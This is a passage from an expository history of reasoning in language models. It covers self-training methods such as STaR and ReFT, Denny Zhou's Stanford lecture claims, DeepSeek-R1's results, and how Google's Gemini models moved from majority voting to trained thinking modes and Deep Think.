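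In these citations, DeepSeek credits the team with showing that written steps and voting help, but not with the idea of training on a model's own attempts. On that subject, *DeepSeek-R1* cites other groups and DeepSeek's own papers. None of the six people who co-wrote all three Google prompting papers is listed as a contributor to *DeepSeek-R1*, so there is no sign of a personnel link like the one between Google and o1.

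### Training on a model's own solutions

In the Stanford lecture, Zhou traced RL fine-tuning through three papers, none of which he co-wrote. The first was *STaR* (2022), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues. In their method, a model writes solutions to questions with known answers, and the researchers fine-tune it on the solutions that reach the right answer. DeepSeek cites *STaR*, and R1's third stage selects its training data in much the same way. Zhou recalled that Zelikman and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost of human labelling. Researchers later saw a larger benefit, because an improved model can write better solutions for the next round of training.

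In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), Huang, Gu and colleagues removed the need for known answers. They applied self-consistency to each question and trained the model on the solutions that reached the most common answer. This is the clearest route from the team's prompting work into training, because it used a method for choosing answers to select training data. Xuezhi Wang, first author of the self-consistency paper, was also a co-author of this one.

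*ReFT* (January 2024), by Luong, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance, used reinforcement learning. In the earlier example with four answers, *STaR* would train the model only on the correct one, while reinforcement learning would also use the three mistakes. DeepSeek does not cite *ReFT*.

In 2025, researchers introduced test-time RL, a reinforcement learning method that uses self-consistency's majority vote as the reward. If three of four answers to the problem about Janet's ducks are $18 and the fourth is $26, the first three earn a reward and the fourth does not, even though nobody has supplied the solution. Like self-consistency, the method can fail when most of the samples are wrong, and training then makes the mistake more likely. R1's training used known answers, so it did not need the vote.

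Reports of models improving through training without known answers also call for some caution. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, three of which used a model's own confidence as the reward. Most had understated how well the models did before training. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than its starting model did when tested properly.

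### Zhou's account of RL fine-tuning

In Zhou's account, the team found in the summer of 2021 that fine-tuning on human solutions generalised badly to new reasoning problems. Collecting more data did not help, and Zhou drew the lesson "don't scale blindly". Later, a member of the team "invented" RL fine-tuning and told Zhou that solutions written by a model could be better for training than human ones, which surprised him.

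Zhou offered no measurements from 2021, but DeepSeek reached a similar view of human solutions. The revised edition of *DeepSeek-R1* argues that reinforcement learning finds ways of reasoning that human-written examples cannot fully teach, and that fine-tuning alone may keep a model from exploring. Even so, DeepSeek found that training R1 on a small, partly human-edited set of examples in its first stage improved on R1-Zero.

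DeepSeek's experiments with smaller models complicate Zhou's explanation. He argued that training should "directly optimize what we want". In mathematical terms, if $R(q, o)$ measures the quality of output $o$ for question $q$, training should adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\,[R(q, o)]$$

The average is over outputs from the model $\pi_\theta$ itself, so the model has to generate its own training data. But a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning reached 47.0% on AIME, while a model of the same size fine-tuned on R1's solutions reached 72.6% without ever learning from its own attempts. Imitation can evidently work very well when the solutions are good enough, although a larger model must first learn to write them.

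Zhou is the only source for the claim that a team member invented RL fine-tuning, and he gave no name, date or paper. Developers had already used reinforcement learning to fit language models to human preferences, so he presumably meant its use on chains of thought with checkable answers.

Zhou was more careful about priority in publishing, calling *ReFT* the earliest academic paper on the subject that he had noticed. DeepSeek cites its own *Math-Shepherd*, from December 2023, as earlier evidence that reinforcement learning helps reasoning. *Math-Shepherd* relied on a learned verifier for single steps, so which paper came first depends on how narrowly one defines the method. ByteDance and DeepSeek published within weeks of each other while OpenAI was working on o1 in private, which fits Zhou's belief that several institutions found the idea independently.

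Zhou also said that a reliable verifier matters most in RL fine-tuning and that the choice of algorithm matters less. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero's success depended heavily on the quality of the reward. It also describes a training run in which the score from a learned helpfulness model kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. These findings support Zhou's point about verifiers but do not show that algorithms are interchangeable. DeepSeek gives as much weight to the base model, which Zhou left out of the comparison. In its early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, answers grew longer and more repetitive, with no meaningful improvement on AIME. Nathan Lambert, in his RLHF Book lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, also lists better base models among the reasons an old idea started to work.

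### Whether base models can already reason

In his slides, Zhou made the stronger claim that base models "are ready to reason" and that "all we need is decoding", meaning a better way of choosing among the texts a model could produce. The evidence was a method that Xuezhi Wang and Zhou had published in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024).

Their method, chain-of-thought decoding, changes only how an answer begins. Zhou's example question is how many apples a person and their father have together if the person has three and the father has two more than that. Greedy decoding gives the wrong answer, "5 apples". Chain-of-thought decoding also tries the next most probable first tokens and continues from each. The answers starting with "I" and "You" reach eight by first finding that the father has five apples, then adding three. The one starting with "We" states eight without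 any steps, and the one starting with "The" gives five.

The method then picks the response whose final answer the model assigns the highest probability. In the example, the model assigned a probability of about 98% to the "8" that followed written steps. Zhou reported that the model's confidence in its answer generally rises sharply after a chain of thought, so a program can find the reasoned answers without knowing which answers are correct.

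This let Zhou explain chain-of-thought prompting, supervised fine-tuning and RL fine-tuning in the same way. Each changes the model's probabilities so that an answer with reasoning, which the model could already produce but ranked too low, comes out first. But the apple problem takes only two additions, and DeepSeek's smaller models show that harder problems require more than the right first token.

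The same month as the lecture, researchers tested a version of this idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A hypothetical case with two problems shows why the choice of $k$ matters. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 10% of samples and problem B in 2%, while the trained model solves A in 90% and never solves B. With one sample per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 6%. With 256 samples per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only A.

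The researchers found this pattern across several model families, model sizes and training algorithms. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning paths were all already present in the base models, and that the trained models could no longer solve some problems that the base models could. This evidence suggests that reinforcement learning, in the form they tested, mainly makes a model find good solutions more reliably. Zhou told the Stanford audience something close to this.

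The finding is weaker evidence about ability than it sounds. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so with unlimited samples it would eventually write any proof. Whether it can do so within a realistic number of attempts is a better measure of ability. Large values of $k$ also make it more likely that a lucky guess will count as a solution.

Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, argued that training can produce something new by combining old skills. A base model may be able to solve a subproblem, check a step and revise a plan, yet rarely do all three in one answer. Training that rewards long, successful combinations could teach it a new general procedure. Researchers at Nvidia reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning extended what a small model could solve. But that model had already learned from R1's solutions before the reinforcement learning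 began, so it is hard to say what the original base model lacked.

DeepSeek addressed a related concern that recent base models appear ready to reason only because their training data includes the output of reasoning models. It applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning can therefore work without such data, even on a small model, if that model is already strong in mathematics.

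Zhou was right that base models contain much of what reinforcement learning needs, since GRPO would have nothing to reward if a model never succeeded. But the claim that "all we need is decoding" goes too far for a model such as R1-Zero, which almost never stopped to reconsider at first and took thousands of training steps to develop the habit. Zhou told a questioner that nobody yet had a good explanation of how training changes a model's probabilities.

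### Tasks without checkable answers

Zhou regarded the need for a verifier as the main limitation of RL fine-tuning. Creative writing has no correct answer to check against. The limitation also applies, less obviously, to everyday programming. A contest problem comes with tests that a program either passes or fails, but programmers at work also care about design, readability and how easily others can build on their code. Zhou therefore expected it to be very hard for AI to solve programming within a few years, although he called the models of the time good coding assistants.

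The team had already extended self-consistency to free-form answers with universal self-consistency, a method published in 2023 that samples several responses and prompts the model to pick the one that agrees best with the rest. For a question about where people drink less coffee than in Mexico, the model chose a response naming Japan, China and India, countries that also appeared in the other responses. Agreement helps in choosing an answer, but it is a poor measure of quality in a story or a software design.

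R1's results fit the distinction between contests and everyday work. It earned a rating of 2,029 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, compared with 1,134 for DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier model. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, the score rose only from V3's 42.0% to 49.2%. DeepSeek gave a more practical reason than Zhou did, saying that evaluating each repair took too long for large-scale reinforcement learning. In the revised edition, it also reported that using a language model to compare answers with a known solution works for short answers but does not extend well to long pieces of writing.

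Models have since improved at programming faster than Zhou expected. By late 2026, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Most programming tests still check whether the code works. The readability and design that Zhou was asking about remain harder to score.

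## Gemini's thinking modes and Zhou's part in them

Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023, a year before it had a reasoning model. It promoted them with a score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Gemini Ultra, the largest model, scored 90.0% and was the first model to pass the estimated human-expert score of 89.8%. Google used a variant of self-consistency to get that result.

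### The vote behind the first Gemini's score

The Gemini Team at Google explained the rule for choosing an answer in *Gemini* (2023). The model writes several chains of thought for each question, for example 8 or 32. If the share of chains that agree on an answer is above a threshold, the system returns that answer. Otherwise it returns the answer the model gives by greedy decoding, with no chain of thought. Google chose the threshold using a separate set of questions.

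Ultra scored 84.0% with greedy answers alone and 85.0% with a vote over 32 chains, both below the previous record of 86.4%. An example with 1,000 questions shows how combining two methods that each score about 85% can reach 90%. The split between the columns is invented, but the totals match Ultra's scores.

| Method | Correct where chains agree (700 questions) | Correct where chains disagree (300 questions) | Total correct |
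|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 32 chains | 665 | 185 | 850 |
| Greedy answer, no chain | 605 | 235 | 840 |
| Combined rule | 665 | 235 | 900 |

When the chains agree, the combined rule and the vote give the same answer, so the rule's five-point advantage must come entirely from questions on which the chains disagree. Ultra did better on those questions without writing any steps. This is awkward for Zhou, whose summary slide at Stanford reads "Reasoning > no reasoning". A likely explanation is that many MMLU questions test recall of law, history or biology, where written steps add little and give the model more chances to go wrong.

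Like Zhou, the Gemini Team treated agreement among samples as a sign of a reliable answer. On GSM8K, Google used ordinary self-consistency and reported 94.4%, up from a previous best of 92% with the same technique. It cited the chain-of-thought and self-consistency papers for these methods, along with at least four other papers that Zhou co-wrote. The influence of Zhou's team is better documented for Gemini than for any other flagship model in this history.

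However, the Gemini Team had borrowed a method for running its models on tests. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the team's report on a later generation, describes the earlier models as answering a user's question immediately. Someone had to prompt them for a chain of thought and count the votes among their answers.

### Flash Thinking and Gemini 2.5

Google launched its first reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, as an experiment in December 2024, three months after o1. Google trained it and its successors with reinforcement learning to use more computation before answering. In a separate thinking stage, the model can run its network tens of thousands of times, roughly once for each token it writes.

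With Gemini 2.5, Google extended thinking to every subject and to questions that include images, audio or video. The model controls how long it thinks, but developers can limit the number of tokens with a "thinking budget". When Google raised this budget, accuracy rose on AIME, GPQA Diamond and a set of programming problems. The extra inference-time compute went into longer chains of thought, not more samples.

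| Model | AIME 2025 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17.5 | 58.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.7 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.0 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.0 | 86.4 |

The first two models in the table answer without thinking. Thinking does not explain the whole jump in scores, because Google also reports that the 2.5 models were considerably better after pre-training, before any reinforcement learning. On the same AIME exam, OpenAI's o3 scored 88.9% and an updated DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.5%, so the three companies had nearly the same scores.

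Google disclosed little about the training and, like OpenAI, named neither the algorithm nor the training problems. It did say that it gave reinforcement learning more computation than before, changed the algorithm to keep long runs stable, and trained the models in settings that required tools or several actions in a row. The rewards came partly from checkable answers and partly from "model-based generative rewards", which presumably means that another model wrote an assessment of each attempt. The second kind could be used for tasks with no single correct answer. Zhou's closing slide at Stanford listed handling such tasks among the next big breakthroughs to aim for.

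All the scores in the table are for single attempts, and Google's rules for such scores forbid majority voting. Only 18 months earlier, Google had introduced Gemini with a score that depended on a vote. Google also reported a second set of results for SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software. In this set, a system could make several attempts and select one, which raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 59.6% to 67.2% and 2.5 Flash's from 48.9% to 60.3%.

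*Gemini 2.5* cites neither the chain-of-thought paper nor the self-consistency paper. Its only reference with Jason Wei as first author is a test of factual accuracy that he wrote at OpenAI. The omission is weak evidence about where thinking came from, because the passages on reinforcement learning and thinking cite only the sources of benchmarks and no research on training methods.

### Deep Think

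In 2025 Google also introduced Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini produces several hypotheses and critiques them before answering. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) used an advanced internal version on open problems, mostly in theoretical computer science. They say it explores several branches of a proof at once and combines them, whereas an ordinary reasoning model follows one chain of thought. Similar models reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

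This version had extra reinforcement learning on multi-step problems and theorem proving, and access to selected good solutions to mathematics problems. Woodruff and colleagues also added a long series of final checks, in which the model repeatedly verified its output before human experts did.

Like self-consistency, Deep Think makes many attempts at one question. Self-consistency then picks the most common final answer, but that would be useless for most of this work. Attempts to prove the same theorem all end with the same statement, whether or not the argument is sound, so Deep Think has to evaluate the arguments themselves.

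Deep Think most resembles the Zhou team's universal self-consistency, which picks the response that agrees best with the others, though that response may not be the soundest. The team also found in 2023 that several copies of a model criticising each other did no better than a simple vote, which gives some reason to doubt the value of Deep Think's critiques. But nobody had trained those models to criticise, and Google may have trained Deep Think to do so. Google's description of Deep Think doesn't compare it with a vote over the same number of samples, so it is hard to tell how much the critiques contribute.

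### Zhou's 2025 puzzle

At Stanford, Zhou used Flash Thinking to argue that language models reason without the exhaustive search of older AI systems. Soon after the model's release, he had asked it to make 2025 from the numbers 1 to 10, using only addition and multiplication and each number once. He chose 2025, the coming year, so that the puzzle would not be in the training data.

A conventional program could try every possible expression. If $a+b$ and $b+a$ count as the same, there are 34,459,425 ways to combine ten numbers two at a time, and $2^9 = 512$ ways to choose the nine operations. That makes about 17.6 billion expressions, many of them equivalent.

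The model started differently. It remarked that the target was large, so multiplication would matter, and that 2025 is 45 × 45. Zhou said that he had not noticed this himself when he made up the question. The model then found that multiplying everything together overshot the target, and began looking for products that would bring it closer to 45. Zhou cut most of the very long chain of thought from his slide. The final answer was:

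$$(10 \times 4 + 5) \times (9 \times 3 + 8 + 7 + 2 + 1) = 45 \times 45 = 2025$$

Zhou called this amazing. The arithmetic is right, but the answer is wrong, because it leaves out the 6. The model's closing sentence states that the expression uses the numbers 1 through 10 exactly once, and Zhou did not point out the mistake. A correct solution is very close. Since 9 × 3 and 3 × 6 + 9 both equal 27, one can replace the other:

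$$(10 \times 4 + 5) \times (3 \times 6 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 2 + 1) = 2025$$

The example still supports part of Zhou's argument. The model found the structure that makes the puzzle manageable, in ordinary language and without a hint. But it then failed to meet a condition that a few lines of code could have checked. Earlier in the lecture, Zhou had quoted the title of "Verification, the key to AI", an article by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, and Zhou's demonstration illustrates it well.

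### Learning and search

In his essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton had argued that two methods, learning and search, keep improving as computers get faster. Based on his puzzle, Zhou told the audience that "we just need learning". He compared the puzzle with the Game of 24, in which players make 24 from four numbers. An earlier method, tree-of-thought prompting, had solved that game by combining a language model with a search procedure. Zhou considered his own puzzle far harder and said that models no longer needed the added search.

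Zhou narrowed his claim when an audience member asked him to explain. He said that people building a model need not keep search in mind, but that the finished model can use search as a tool, for instance by writing a program to solve the puzzle. He accepted that search can raise accuracy on any problem, but said that whether to use it depended on whether one wanted intelligence or just the result of a search.

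This narrower claim is easier to defend. In the puzzle, the model tried an approach, dropped it and tried another, which is a modest kind of search. It learned to do this in training, without a programmer writing a search procedure. But building a model still involves search, because RL fine-tuning depends on trying many solutions and reinforcing the good ones.

Deep Think fits the claim less well. Google built it to explore in parallel as it produces an answer, and Woodruff and colleagues write that this approach agrees with earlier research on tree-based search in mathematics. In one of their case studies, on a physics problem about cosmic strings, the system proposed derivations, wrote code to check them numerically and abandoned the branches that failed. Google had already combined a model with search in AlphaCode 2, a 2023 programming system built on Gemini that ranked in the top 15%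 of entrants on Codeforces.

Zhou's advice also goes beyond learning. His summary slide includes the line "Aggregating multiple answers > one answer". Voting is a step added after training, even though it is not a tree search. It would be pointless if training had already made the first answer as good as possible. "We just need learning" works better as advice about how to train a model than as a description of how Google gets its best results.

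### Zhou's role in Gemini

The host who introduced Zhou at Stanford said that Zhou's team had created core capabilities behind Gemini's reasoning, but did not name them. Speakers often supply the text of such introductions. In the lecture, Zhou talked about Flash Thinking as a model he had tried after Google released it, not as one he had built.

The contributor list in *Gemini* is more specific, but it predates the thinking modes. It ranks people by their role in the project, in random order within each rank. Zhou is listed as a "contributor", meaning someone "partially involved with the effort". Xuezhi Wang has the same rank, as do Xinyun Chen, who worked with Zhou on universal self-consistency, and Shixiang Shane Gu, a co-author of the "Let's think step by step" paper. Thang Luong and Jack Rae are one rank higher, as "core contributors", a rank for people who had significant impact throughout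 the project.

Quoc Le and Ed Chi, who also co-wrote the prompting papers, had more senior positions. Le was an overall technical lead for the Gemini app, and Chi co-led the app's research. Their roles show that people from the group had influence over Gemini, but not that they developed its reasoning.

People other than Zhou led much of the reinforcement learning for the first Gemini. David Silver co-led fine-tuning, and Ioannis Antonoglou and Julian Schrittwieser co-led reinforcement learning techniques. All three had worked on AlphaGo at DeepMind, so Google had a second source of expertise in training a model on its own attempts, developed independently of chain-of-thought prompting.

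The press has most clearly credited Rae with the thinking models. According to Reuters' *Zuckerberg's Meta Superintelligence Labs poaches top AI talent in Silicon Valley* (2025), Rae "spearheaded the reasoning development for Gemini 2.5" and had also been a technical lead for Gemini's pre-training. Zhou's team may still have contributed substantially, since a project's leader may rely on methods that others developed, but Rae's reported role makes it hard to describe Gemini's thinking modes as Zhou's project. The published record supports the more limited claim that Zhou's team supplied well-known methods and some of the people, and that a much larger organisation turned reasoning into a product.

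Some of those people have since left, including Rae, whom Meta hired for its superintelligence group in 2025. Reuters's list of hires also included Pei Sun, who had worked on Gemini's post-training and reasoning, and Hongyu Ren, the o1 developer who advised against telling that model to think step by step. Wei and Chung joined too, so the group had researchers from the reasoning projects at both Google and OpenAI. In July 2025, Google named Xuezhi Wang, Le, Chi and Gu among the contributors to *Gemini 2.5*.
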